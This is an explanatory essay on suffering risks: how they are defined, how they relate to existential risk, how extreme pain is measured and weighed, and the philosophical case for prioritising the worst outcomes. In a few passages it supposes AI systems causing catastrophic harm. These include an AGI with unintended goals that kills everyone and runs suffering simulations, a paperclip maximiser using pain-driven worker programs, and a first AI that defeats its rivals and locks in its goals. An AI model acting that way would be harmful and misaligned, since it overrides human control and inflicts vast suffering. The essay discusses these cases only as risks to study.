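# Suffering risks and outcomes worse than extinction

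## What counts as a suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea grew out of the study of human extinction. Writers on the long-term future had mostly asked whether humanity would survive, before some took up the question of how much suffering a surviving civilisation, or whatever replaced it, might contain. Most s-risk scenarios involve space settlement, very large populations and minds unlike human ones.

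Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, introduces the subject to newcomers with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to make copies of human minds work as household servants. When one copy, Greta, refuses, he speeds up the computer she runs on so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel does not call this an s-risk because it happens to a single mind, but it would become one if the same thing happened to an enormous population of copies.

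The story describes a harm only if Greta is sentient, meaning that she has subjective experiences and can suffer. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it, and her months alone would have strongly negative valence. Greta is a digital mind, meaning one that runs on computer hardware, and whether such a mind would feel anything is an open question. Daniel reads most current philosophy of mind as allowing digital sentience in principle, while *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) treats it as a controversial position that some theories of consciousness support.

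Lock-in occurs when the world enters a state that persists for a very long time, for instance because a regime or a machine has made its goals impossible to dislodge. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. If there is a 99% chance of a future with 1 unit of suffering and a 1% chance of a future with 10,000 units, expected suffering is 0.99 + 100, or about 101 units. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely future.

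### An absolute threshold and a relative one

The definition at the head of this section follows Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a paper on AI systems far more capable than people. They require severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They mean "astronomical" almost literally, citing one estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. They argue that if even a small fraction of such a population lived in hellish conditions, the resulting suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

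Baumann (2017) words the threshold a little differently, as suffering "vastly exceeding anything we've done so far". Read strictly, this compares future suffering with the suffering humans have caused and leaves out what wild animals suffered before humans existed. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018) instead takes current suffering as the baseline and requires several orders of magnitude more. These baselines could differ greatly, and neither Baumann nor Sotala and Gloor quantify them. The threshold is still clear enough to settle the closest real case, animal farming. It killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites, but Baumann holds that it falls short of an s-risk because its scope is not astronomical.

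David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had used a different definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering here includes only action-relevant suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. This excludes suffering in a galaxy that nobody from Earth can ever reach, however much there is. The published text of Daniel's talk contains both definitions, the relative one in its opening note and the absolute one in the body.

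The absolute and relative thresholds agree in many scenarios, but not in all. Let H be all the suffering in Earth's history. Suppose the expected future suffering that people can influence is a trillion times H, and a disaster in a remote colony then causes a thousand times H. The disaster meets the absolute threshold for an s-risk, but it falls far short of the relative one because it is only a billionth of the expected total.

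A risk can also meet the relative definition but not the absolute one. Suppose space settlement proves impossible and humanity has only a few centuries left, so that expected future suffering is a tenth of H. A cruel institution that adds a twentieth of H would account for half of that total but fall far short of the absolute threshold. Reading "cosmically" as setting a minimum amount of suffering avoids this result and makes the relative definition a stricter version of the absolute one.

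The absolute threshold needs no forecast, but it can include events that hardly matter to someone trying to reduce future suffering as a whole. The relative threshold suits that person better, but it requires an estimate of total expected future suffering, which nobody can make with any confidence. It also shifts as beliefs change. If researchers came to think that very bad futures were more likely, the expected total would rise, and some events that had counted as s-risks would no longer count.

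The definition is also ambiguous about whether an event's probability affects its significance. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a thousand times the total expected suffering would be overwhelmingly significant by size, but would contribute only a millionth of that total. The wording of the Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests judging by size, though a reader who wants to use the definition to set priorities would probably judge by contribution.

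Philosophers face much the same choice with the older concept of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes ex post definitions, which are based on what an event brings about, from ex ante definitions, which are based on the loss one could expect beforehand. She points out that under an ex post definition, helping somebody across a road counts as an existential catastrophe if it changes who is later born and this leads to a permanent tyranny after a century. The absolute definition of s-risks can produce the same odd result. The relative definition is a hybrid, since it compares what an event brings about with a benchmark that is itself an expectation.

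### Existential risk, extinction and fates worse than either

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition therefore covers some outcomes in which intelligent life survives, as well as extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

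Althaus and Gloor object that Bostrom's definition lumps events that lead to vast suffering together with events that merely end humanity or stunt it. Sotala and Gloor make the same point using Bostrom's grid, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For one person, a stolen car is endurable, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is worse than terminal, or "hellish". For the whole world, the three entries are a thinning ozone layer, extinction and a global hellscape. Bostrom's 2013 chart included the word "hellish" but placed no outcome under it.

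Extinction and vast suffering are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Humanity goes extinct | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | An AI with goals its makers never intended kills everyone, then runs huge numbers of simulations whose inhabitants suffer | A spacefaring civilisation lives off the forced labour of astronomically many digital minds |
| **No vast suffering** | A pandemic kills everyone and nothing intelligent takes humanity's place | A nuclear war leaves a small population at subsistence level for good |

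The bottom right cell also includes every good future, so the table sorts outcomes in general, not only catastrophes. The contents of the top left cell depend on what "extinction" means. If it means the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, the AI in the example counts as a survivor, and the example no longer belongs in that cell. The cell would then include only suffering that occurs without any intelligent agent from Earth, such as the suffering of wild animals on planets that settlers had stocked with them before dying out.

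Daniel presents s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but qualifies the claim. In a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, an s-risk has come true. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could still regard this universe as fulfilling humanity's potential, so that no existential catastrophe has occurred. Someone who gives suffering much more weight would deny that it fulfils that potential. Whether every s-risk is an existential risk therefore depends on how much happiness one requires to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

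Greaves's broader definitions have the same dependence. For simplicity, she counts anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. But she notes that views with a very strong priority on reducing suffering may not regard premature extinction as bad at all, so people who hold them would need another benchmark. Dividing outcomes into catastrophe and success also ignores considerable differences within each category. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues on related grounds against making existential risk the sole priority, since many interventions can change the long-term future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe.

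Hyperexistential risk is defined entirely by comparison with extinction. Yudkowsky (2017) uses the term in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which discusses the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He applies it to any AGI that would bring about something worse than a quick death for everyone and a universe turned into paperclips, which stand for any worthless but painless use of matter. If an AGI holds an exact description of everything people value and maximises it, flipping one sign would make the AGI minimise what they value instead. Without such a description, a flipped sign would not direct the AGI towards states that people consider worse than death.

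This term is defined by how bad an outcome is, not how much suffering it contains, so it only partly overlaps with s-risk. If an AI tortured the eight billion people now alive for a year and then killed them, that would be worse than if it killed them quickly and filled the universe with paperclips, but the total suffering might be far less than Earth has already seen. Conversely, a happy galactic civilisation could include a miserable minority that was a tiny share of the population but large enough to make the outcome an s-risk, and many people would still prefer that civilisation to a universe of paperclips.

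Yudkowsky expects hyperexistential catastrophes to be a narrow target because an AGI would have to want, or at least identify, particular very bad states. Daniel's examples suggest the target could be wider. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations with sentient inhabitants to learn about paperclip production or to estimate its chances of meeting aliens. It might also use worker programs that learn through pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. If such programs can suffer, the maximiser could produce an outcome worse than Yudkowsky's paperclip benchmark without representing human values at all.

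### Hard cases

Althaus and Gloor consider an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that contains 10^35 happy ones. They call it an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would be better if those beings were happy too. The unhappy beings are only one in ten billion, which would be less than one person in today's population, but they outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by a factor of about a hundred trillion. If their suffering is severe, the event meets the absolute threshold.

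It is less clear that the case passes the Center on Long-Term Risk essay's own test. Suppose that one life in a million would go badly anyway in a future of that size. There would then be 10^29 miserable lives without the event, and the event would increase that number by 0.01%. Althaus and Gloor's conclusion holds only if the rest of the expected future contains little suffering, an assumption they do not state in the example.

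Sotala and Gloor divide such cases more finely. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time suffers so badly that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some time have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when counting everyone who will ever live. The case of 10^25 and 10^35 can only be an astronomical suffering outcome, assuming the happy and unhappy beings live at the same time. These categories matter because a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept an astronomical or even a net suffering outcome if it allowed greater happiness elsewhere or later, but would never accept a pan-generational one.

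The definitions divide differently over a universe of mildly unhappy minds. Suppose 10^35 beings each lead a life slightly worse than no life, dull and achy, with nobody in agony. Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk requires severe suffering, so this universe doesn't qualify. Yet their simplified scoring gives every predominantly unhappy life −1, which makes this universe a pan-generational net suffering outcome, their worst category. Althaus and Gloor's definition refers to amounts of suffering and has no severity condition, so it would include this universe if small pains add up to large amounts, which many people deny. The severity condition probably reflects what writers on s-risks have in mind, since their examples are torture, confinement and factory farms.

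The definitions cover voluntary as well as involuntary suffering. If an enormous population of digital minds freely chose lives of painful discipline, the outcome could still qualify. DiGiovanni notes this in a footnote but discusses only involuntary suffering, because its badness is less disputed and the argument for priority does not depend on voluntary suffering.

The last case is a permanent dystopia that never leaves Earth, which Greaves would count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a regime keeps ten billion people at a time in misery for a hundred million years. At a century per life, that is 10^16 wretched lives, about a hundred thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. Their suffering would far exceed all human suffering so far. Whether it would far exceed all suffering on Earth depends on how much animals have suffered over a comparable or longer period, and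 on how one weighs a fish or a mouse against a person. A dystopia lasting a thousand years would almost certainly not qualify as a suffering risk.

The relative test depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative futures also stay on Earth, the regime accounts for most expected suffering and qualifies. If they include settled galaxies with 10^25 minds per star, even a small chance of misery there could add far more expected suffering than the regime does, so the regime might not qualify. It might even reduce total suffering by keeping everyone on Earth, though it would still be a catastrophe by nearly any other standard.

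### Three kinds of cause

Baumann divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else. Factory farming is a small-scale example, and the equivalent in a settled galaxy might be an economy that runs on digital workers whose distress nobody notices or pays to prevent. In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, as when a dictator with advanced technology punishes enemies endlessly. In a natural s-risk, no agent causes the suffering, and the standard example is wild animals suffering on a great many planets. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying because there is no evidence so far that other planets have such animals, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

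The same kind of suffering can fall into different categories depending on its origin. Baumann counts the suffering of wild animals on a distant planet as natural if they evolved there unaided, but as incidental if human settlers brought them there while making the planet habitable, even though each animal's life may be no different.

Greta's case is hard to classify as either incidental or agential. Matt takes no pleasure in her distress and would happily do without it, which suggests it is incidental. But he inflicts it deliberately, to break her will. DiGiovanni meets the same problem with slavery, which he uses as an example of incidental suffering while setting aside corporal punishment as intentional. By that reasoning, Matt's act is agential. DiGiovanni also classes conflict between AI systems as agential, since one side may create suffering as a tactic even though no side wants it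 for its own sake. Daniel instead divides the cases into evil intent, accident and conflict, partly to argue that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The two schemes are compatible, but readers who associate "agential" with sadists will underestimate how much that category includes.

The boundary of natural s-risks is also unclear when suffering could be prevented but isn't. DiGiovanni's main concern in this category is a future civilisation that could relieve suffering on other planets but doesn't, out of indifference, a wish to leave nature undisturbed, or fear of making things worse. The label "natural" fits because the civilisation didn't cause the suffering. But someone who sees no moral difference between causing harm and allowing it could equally class this as an incidental s-risk, like the case of the economy in which workers suffer because nobody will pay to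 prevent it.

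## Measuring and weighing extreme suffering

Applying either the absolute or the relative definition of a suffering risk means adding up experiences as different as a dull ache and a fatal burn. Suppose a patient rates a headache 2 out of 10 and a burn 8. One can ask how intense each pain feels to her and what the ratio between them is, since the burn might be four times as intense as the headache or four hundred times. Even if it is exactly four times as intense, there is still the moral question of whether an hour of the burn matters as much as four hours of the headache, or much more. Better instruments might one day settle the questions about intensity, but not the moral question.

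### Pain scales and their ceilings

Doctors commonly ask patients to rate their pain as a whole number from 0, for no pain, to 10, for the worst pain possible. This works well for following one patient over time, because the number only has to rise when the pain gets worse, but comparing patients is harder. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* gives the example of a child with a skinned knee and a patient in great pain from fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain across the body. Both might answer 7. If researchers ask them to rate their pain against a bright light instead, the patient might stay at 7 while the child drops to 3. The method assumes that the light looks about equally bright to both, which is probably safer than assuming they share the same idea of the worst pain possible.

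Another problem is that someone who has called a broken arm a 9 has almost no room left on the scale if something far worse happens. Cluster headache shows how much this can matter. Its attacks cause pain behind one eye, last from 15 minutes to three hours, and often come several times a day for weeks. Science Trends' *Cluster Headache* reports a survey in which 1,500 patients scored their attacks at 9.7 on average, against 7.2 for childbirth, 6.6 for kidney stones and 6.3 for a gunshot wound. Patients who have had several of these conditions can compare them better than most people can, but they may not be typical. Patient Care Online's *Cluster Headache Pain and Symptomatology* (2021) describes a similar questionnaire, which 1,604 people filled in online, and people with the worst attacks may have been the most eager to answer.

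If the scale is linear, a cluster headache is about 1.35 times as intense as childbirth. But patients who use the KIP scale, a 0–10 scale made for cluster headaches, treat a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. On that basis, the same two averages imply that a cluster headache is about 3.2 times as intense as childbirth.

Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that pain scales are roughly logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the intensity instead of adding a fixed amount. He starts from Weber's law, which holds that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it changes by a certain proportion, so someone who cannot tell 100 grams from 105 cannot tell 200 from 210 either. This could be because the sense organs compress strong signals before anyone feels them, but for pain and pleasure, he thinks it more likely that the feeling itself keeps growing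 and people get worse at telling intense feelings apart.

His other evidence includes the sting scale of the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. Schmidt said that each number stood for about ten times the pain of the one below, which would make a 4 about 1,000 times as painful as a 1. The KIP rule is much less steep. If it holds evenly along the scale, a KIP 10 is about 63 times as intense as a KIP 1. Both rules are based on the impressions of people with unusual experience of pain, not on experiments. Calling a pain scale "logarithmic" also doesn't specify how large its steps are.

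### A survey of the worst experiences

Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, tested the idea in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For $1.75 each, 110 workers named their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences, scored them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times as intense the top experience was as the runner-up. He threw out 13 responses that seemed to come from bots, leaving 97.

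*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), a journal article on the same survey, defines this claim as the view that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest and occur often enough to matter for policy. The rival view is that the range is no more than a factor of ten, or that anything beyond it is too rare to matter.

The median respondent rated their worst pain twice as intense as their second worst, and the median ratio for pleasure was also two. The article estimates that around six such steps separate the mildest pain from one 100 times as intense, although six doublings give a factor of 64 and seven give 128. Nobody measured the steps below the first, and the gap between a person's worst and second-worst experiences is often the largest in their ranking, so assuming the same ratio throughout probably overstates the full range.

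The simulations also support less than they seem to. Gómez-Emilsson drew 17,000 days of pain for each of 100 imaginary 45-year-olds from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of pain follows a bell curve. The ratios between their worst and second-worst days looked much like the survey's answers. When pain itself followed a bell curve, no ratio went above about 1.3. But his log-normal settings (a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5) also make a typical person's worst day more than a hundred million times as painful as their median day, which nothing in the survey supports. The journal article uses a much narrower log-normal curve, but it rescales the real and simulated ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. The good match it finds is therefore in the shape of the distribution and is little evidence of the size of the ratios.

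Few of the survey's respondents are likely to have felt the most extreme pains, and their lists mixed bodily pain with grief. Eleven people rated the death of a mother 9.4 on average, and nine rated kidney stones 5.97. The questions did not specify how long an "experience" lasted, so it could have meant a minute or a month. Gómez-Emilsson dropped the comparison of the second- and third-worst pains because he had written "better" where he meant "worse". The journal article calls the respondents highly educated because they had "a master's qualification", but the 2019 essay suggests that this was "Masters", a Mechanical Turk status for workers with a good record of approved tasks.

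Among the 65 people whose pain answers were clear enough to check, 86% stated a larger ratio between the intensities of two pains than their own 0–10 scores implied. Scores of 10 and 8, for example, imply that one pain is 1.25 times as intense as the other. The article proposes that people use the scale in a roughly linear way up to 8 or 9, then fit a tenfold range or more into what is left. Exaggeration would produce the same pattern, since "ten times worse" often just means "much worse", and the survey had no questions to test for it.

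An evolutionary argument supports the opposite view. Intense feelings presumably use energy, so natural selection should have made pain only as strong as needed to make an animal act. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* responds that many sources of pain can, in rare cases, occur together, and that a system able to register all of them at once needs a lot of spare range. This is possible, but it does not show how much range evolution provided.

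Some critics doubt that the size of the range is a real fact, because one can mark a ruler in metres or millimetres without changing any lengths. The article answers with a thought experiment in which pain rises from nothing by tiny amounts and the subject reports each noticeable increase. More reports would mean a wider range of experience. This may well show that the range is real, but counting reports would not measure ratios of intensity if Gómez-Emilsson's reading of Weber's law is right. If every noticeable step multiplies intensity by 1.05, a hundredfold range contains about 94 steps and a ten-thousandfold range about 189, only about twice as many.

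### Adding up time in pain

Welfare Footprint, a project that estimates the suffering of farmed animals, sorts pain into four categories (Annoying, Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating) and counts the time an animal spends in each, without choosing a ratio at the start. Its *Pain Intensity Categories* uses "pain" to cover fear, hunger and frustration as well as injury. The project describes Disabling pain as continuously distressing, preventing most enjoyment and often needing stronger drugs or higher doses to relieve.

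The method estimates average pain across a population by multiplying the time an affected animal spends in pain by the share of animals affected. In Welfare Footprint's example, if a condition causes 10 hours of Disabling pain and affects 70% of a flock, the average is 7 hours per bird. This average doesn't show how suffering is distributed. An average of one second of Excruciating pain per bird could mean one second for every bird, or almost 17 minutes for one bird in a thousand.

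The categories alone are sometimes enough to show which of two practices is worse. Many slaughterhouses stun chickens by passing them through electrified water. With effective stunning, Welfare Footprint estimates that the average broiler chicken spends 62 seconds in Hurtful pain, 70 in Disabling pain and 1 in Excruciating pain. When operators set the current low to limit damage to the carcass, the estimates are 68, 156 and 70 seconds. These are midpoints of uncertain ranges, but the low current is worse in all three categories, so it is worse however the categories are weighted.

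Most comparisons are less straightforward, such as 100 days of continuous mild pain against one hour of excruciating pain. If an hour of mild pain has a weight of 1, the 100 days total 2,400. Three possible weights for the excruciating hour can then be compared with that total.

| Weight of excruciating pain | 100 days of mild pain | One hour of excruciating pain | Which is worse | Share of the combined total from the one hour |
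|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 | The mild pain | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 | The mild pain | 29% |
| 100,000 | 2,400 | 100,000 | The excruciating pain | 98% |

The ranking flips at a weight of 2,400, and the evidence on intensity is far too imprecise to show whether the right weight is above or below that. The weight also combines a judgement about how intense the pain is with a judgement about how much each unit of intensity matters morally. One person might choose 1,000 because she thinks excruciating pain is 1,000 times as intense as mild pain. Another might choose 1,000 because he thinks it is 100 times as intense and that each unit of intensity matters ten times as much when the pain is that severe. An analyst who uses the second person's weight and then adds a further moral priority for severe pain has counted the priority twice.

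Official health statistics also involve a choice of this kind. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a standard unit for the burden of disease, gives each condition a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state equivalent to death. *Most painful condition known to mankind* reports a proposal by Mario Peres, president-elect of the International Headache Society, to give cluster headache a weight of 0.70, close to the highest existing weight of 0.79, for a severe stroke combined with heart failure and dementia. The paper also objects that the DALY is a poor measure of extreme suffering. Because the weights stop at 1, a year in the worst condition can never count for more than a year of lost life. Researchers have explored measures that instead count time above a threshold of severity, such as years lived with severe suffering and days lived with extreme suffering. These keep milder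 pain from dominating the total, but ignore anything below the threshold.

### Exchange rates between suffering and happiness

An exchange rate is the amount of happiness needed, under a given value system, to outweigh a given amount of suffering. In the simplest version, a future with H units of happiness and S units of suffering has the value H − kS, where k is the exchange rate. A classical utilitarian sets k at 1. In Daniel's universe, which is three quarters happiness and one quarter suffering, the happiness outweighs the suffering if k is below 3, assuming both are equally intense. In Althaus and Gloor's future of 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, it does so if k is below ten billion.

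The formula needs a common unit for happiness and suffering, which nobody has. If the unit is an hour of experience, k must also account for any difference in intensity between the worst pains and the best pleasures. If the unit already includes intensity, k reflects only moral priority. Two people can therefore agree on k = 1,000 per hour for different reasons, one because she thinks agony is far more intense than joy, the other because he thinks suffering matters more at equal intensity. New evidence about intensity should change her value of k but might not change his.

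Some people would not accept any finite k for the worst suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and unceasing suffering of trillions of beings, and calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". The problem arises even if these beings are a tiny minority in an otherwise flourishing civilisation. Theories built on this refusal are part of the moral argument for putting the worst outcomes first.

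### Lexical views and the sequence argument

The refusal is an example of a lexical view, which holds that no amount of one thing can outweigh a certain amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, gives the example that a long enough period of torture is worse than any duration of mild headaches. This is weak lexicality, because it may take a good deal of torture to be worse than any amount of headache. Under strong lexicality, even the smallest amount of torture would be worse. Knutsson separates claims like these, which rank one bad thing against another, from the claim that some bads cannot be counterbalanced by any goods, and a person can accept either kind of claim without the other.

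In everyday choices, a lexical view may be hard to tell apart from one that gives extreme suffering a very large finite weight. Someone who counts an hour of torture as equal to 100 million hours of headache would accept the torture only to prevent more than 11,000 years of headache. The two views give different answers when the numbers are astronomical, as they are in most s-risk scenarios. If 10^35 beings each have a headache for an hour, the finite weight makes the headaches far worse than the hour of torture, while the lexical view still ranks the torture as worse.

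The sequence argument is the best-known objection. It starts with an hour of torture and replaces it with pain that is 10% less intense but lasts ten times as long, spread over as many people as necessary. That seems worse overall. The argument then repeats this change many times. If torture is 1,000 times as intense as a mild headache, 66 changes bring the pain down to headache level, with 10^66 hours of it. If each stage is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B, and B than C, then A is worse than C), the headaches are worse than the torture. The steps also need a minimum size, because if they kept shrinking, the sequence could go on forever without getting near a headache.

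One reply accepts that there is a sharp break somewhere. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem, as the Center for Reducing Suffering recounts, places it between discomfort and "genuine pain". The center points out that nearly everyone already accepts one such break, between neutral states and slightly bad ones. No quantity of neutral experience adds up to a pinprick, even though a pain can fade to neutral gradually. But this is because any number of zeros add up to zero, which gives no reason to expect a break between two pains that are both bad.

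In *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding adds that the threshold can lie in how a pain feels rather than at an exact temperature of a hot object, since feelings might jump where the stimulus changes smoothly. Gómez-Emilsson describes something like this from the eight hours his hands burned after he cut a very hot pepper. The sensations were scattered at what he rated 4 out of 10, but at 5 they seemed to lock together into waves that felt different in kind. This is one man's introspection about moderate pain, and a jump in how pain feels would not have to be an infinite jump in how bad it is.

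A more technical reply avoids any sharp break. Vinding defends it with worked examples in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020). Suppose, to take a simple invented case, that each torture adds 10 units of badness, without limit. The first migraine adds 2 units, but later ones add less and less, and no number of migraines can total more than 50. Each extra mild headache also adds less than the one before, and headaches can never total more than 5. Enough headaches are worse than one migraine, and enough migraines are worse than one torture, so no neighbouring pair shows the sharp break that seemed implausible. Yet one torture is worse than any number of headaches. The sequence fails because migraines must total more than 10 units to outweigh a torture, and headaches never reach 10.

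This reply has drawbacks that are easy to miss. In the example, a new headache counts for almost nothing once there are enough others, although it hurts the person who has it just as much as the first one hurt somebody else. The reply also softens the break without removing it, since a handful of migraines still outweighs any number of headaches.

Knutsson questions the logic of the chain instead. He allows "at least as bad as" to be true to a degree, as "tall" is. Suppose each of the 66 steps is 99% true. Under one version of transitivity, the conclusion is also 99% true. Under a weaker version, the 1% shortfalls add up, so the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 34% true. Knutsson finds that several strong forms of transitivity make the sequence argument valid and that weaker forms do not. He tentatively considers nearly all the forms that make it valid intuitively problematic,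 but says a few moderately strong ones might be acceptable. The argument is therefore less conclusive than it appears, though defenders of lexicality still have something to explain.

Critics also distrust the intuition behind lexical views because people are bad at grasping large numbers and may fail to imagine how bad 10^66 hours of headache would be. Vinding's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (2022) responds that people who have never been in agony may also fail to imagine how bad it is. Both failures seem real, and they bias judgment in opposite directions. Correcting for the second would mean giving agony more weight, but a higher finite weight would do this just as well as a lexical one.

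### Animals and digital minds

Animals cannot rate their own pain, so researchers infer it from behaviour, injuries, physiology and the effects of painkillers. Behaviour can mislead because prey species, as Welfare Footprint notes, are less likely to show pain openly, and a hen that sits still may be calm or badly hurt. Comparing species is even harder. The four categories are meant to be absolute, so an hour of Excruciating pain would count the same in a shrimp as in a person if shrimp can feel such pain, but no measurement has established whether they can.

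Digital minds lack most of these clues. A program can print "9 out of 10" because someone wrote it to, and it has no wounds to examine and no nervous system to compare with a human one. A tally in clock time would also miss almost all of Greta's suffering, because her months of solitary confinement lasted only seconds by the clock. A usable measure would have to count time as she experienced it, and nobody knows how to infer that from a computer's operations. The human ceiling might not apply either, since a designed mind could in principle have a range of feeling that no animal has evolved.

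## The argument for putting the worst outcomes first

The usual argument for putting suffering risks ahead of poverty, disease or human extinction has three premises, which Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, calls longtermism, suffering focus and worst-case focus. Longtermism is the view that people who want to do good should concentrate on the long-term future. Suffering focus is the view that preventing severe suffering takes priority over other aims for that future, such as ensuring that humanity flourishes. Worst-case focus is the view that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent very bad outcomes rather than improve ordinary ones.

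Someone who rejects any one of these premises will have different priorities. If she rejects longtermism, she might campaign against today's factory farms. If she rejects suffering focus, she might try to prevent extinction. If she rejects only worst-case focus, she might try to rid the future of familiar kinds of suffering. Baumann thinks people can hold each premise to varying degrees, and he accepts moderate versions of all of them.

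### Influence over the distant future

The moral part of longtermism is that suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and that future beings will probably far outnumber those alive now. Discounting the future would mean giving later suffering less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an injury a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 as much as an equally painful injury today.

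The practical part is harder to defend. Baumann points out that if the future is very large, many people will shape it, and each will have very little influence. Suppose 10^16 people share control equally over a future that contains 10^16 lives. Each person's share of the influence is then worth one life, because the two numbers cancel out.

Baumann replies that the shares are probably not equal, because people alive now can influence all later generations, who cannot influence them. Lock-in would make the shares much more unequal, because people alive before it would have far more influence than anyone born afterwards. DiGiovanni adds that these people would only have to predict events up to the point of lock-in, so it matters less that nobody can foresee an action's effects over millions of years. He suggests that the first AI able to defeat its rivals and protect its own goals could cause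 lock-in.

This reply works only if lock-in is fairly close and people can tell which possible state would be worse. DiGiovanni concedes that telling this may be very difficult. If lock-in is far off, Baumann would aim to improve civilisation over the next century or two, or invest money for later use. Both seem reasonable, but they are much more modest than deciding what happens to whole galaxies.

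### Negative utilitarianism and the case against it

Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. Ord describes several versions in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. In the absolute version, happiness counts for nothing. In lexical versions, it counts, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering, or suffering beyond some threshold. The weak version gives suffering more weight than happiness, but only finitely more. Suffering-focused ethics also includes non-utilitarian views, such as those that combine a strong duty to relieve suffering with respect for people's rights.

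The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world, because this would prevent much more suffering than it caused. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* responds that defenders of the view dispute whether this follows in practice. It adds that classical utilitarianism also has shocking implications, since it would justify torturing someone for any length of time if this created enough bliss elsewhere. Smart's objection still seems sound in theory if the destruction would be certain and painless. But several philosophers give suffering priority and also prohibit killing, and the argument about s-risks works equally well with that combination.

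Ord also imagines a utopia full of love and joy whose inhabitants could end up with no pleasures beyond potatoes and piped music, though without suffering. An absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent to the change. A lexical one would insist on it if it spared one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the example is unfair because it starts with the utopia and then takes it away. The Center would rather start with no world and ask whether to create a joyful one or one whose inhabitants are calm and untroubled. This weakens the example, since nobody loses anything, but many people would still choose the joyful world.

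Weak negative utilitarianism avoids these results, so Ord asks what unit it uses to compare happiness with suffering. If the unit is moral importance, one unit of each must matter equally, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If the unit is how much something contributes to a person's wellbeing, the view implies that some choices that benefit everyone are bad. Suppose each person wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts 10 times as much as happiness, the trade is worth 10 − 50 = −40, which makes it bad even though everyone is better off.

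The Center for Reducing Suffering proposes measuring happiness and suffering by the intensity of the feeling instead. A defender of the weak view can then say that intense suffering reduces wellbeing more than equally intense happiness increases it, so morality no longer conflicts with people's interests. But people who knowingly accept some pain for pleasure may disagree about what is good for them. The defender then has to say that they are mistaken or let their choices determine how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering.

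In Ord's example, the pain and the pleasure also belong to the same person. In an s-risk, the people who suffer and the people who are happy are usually different. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, objected especially to balancing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Someone can consistently think that the pleasure of a race can make up for a runner's own sore legs but not for someone else's torture.

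Ord offers another explanation of why negative utilitarianism appeals to people. He asks readers to choose between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Those who prefer the second may care mainly about helping the worst off, which doesn't require negative utilitarianism. However, this explanation barely weakens the case for reducing s-risks, because the victims of an s-risk would be among the worst-off beings ever to exist.

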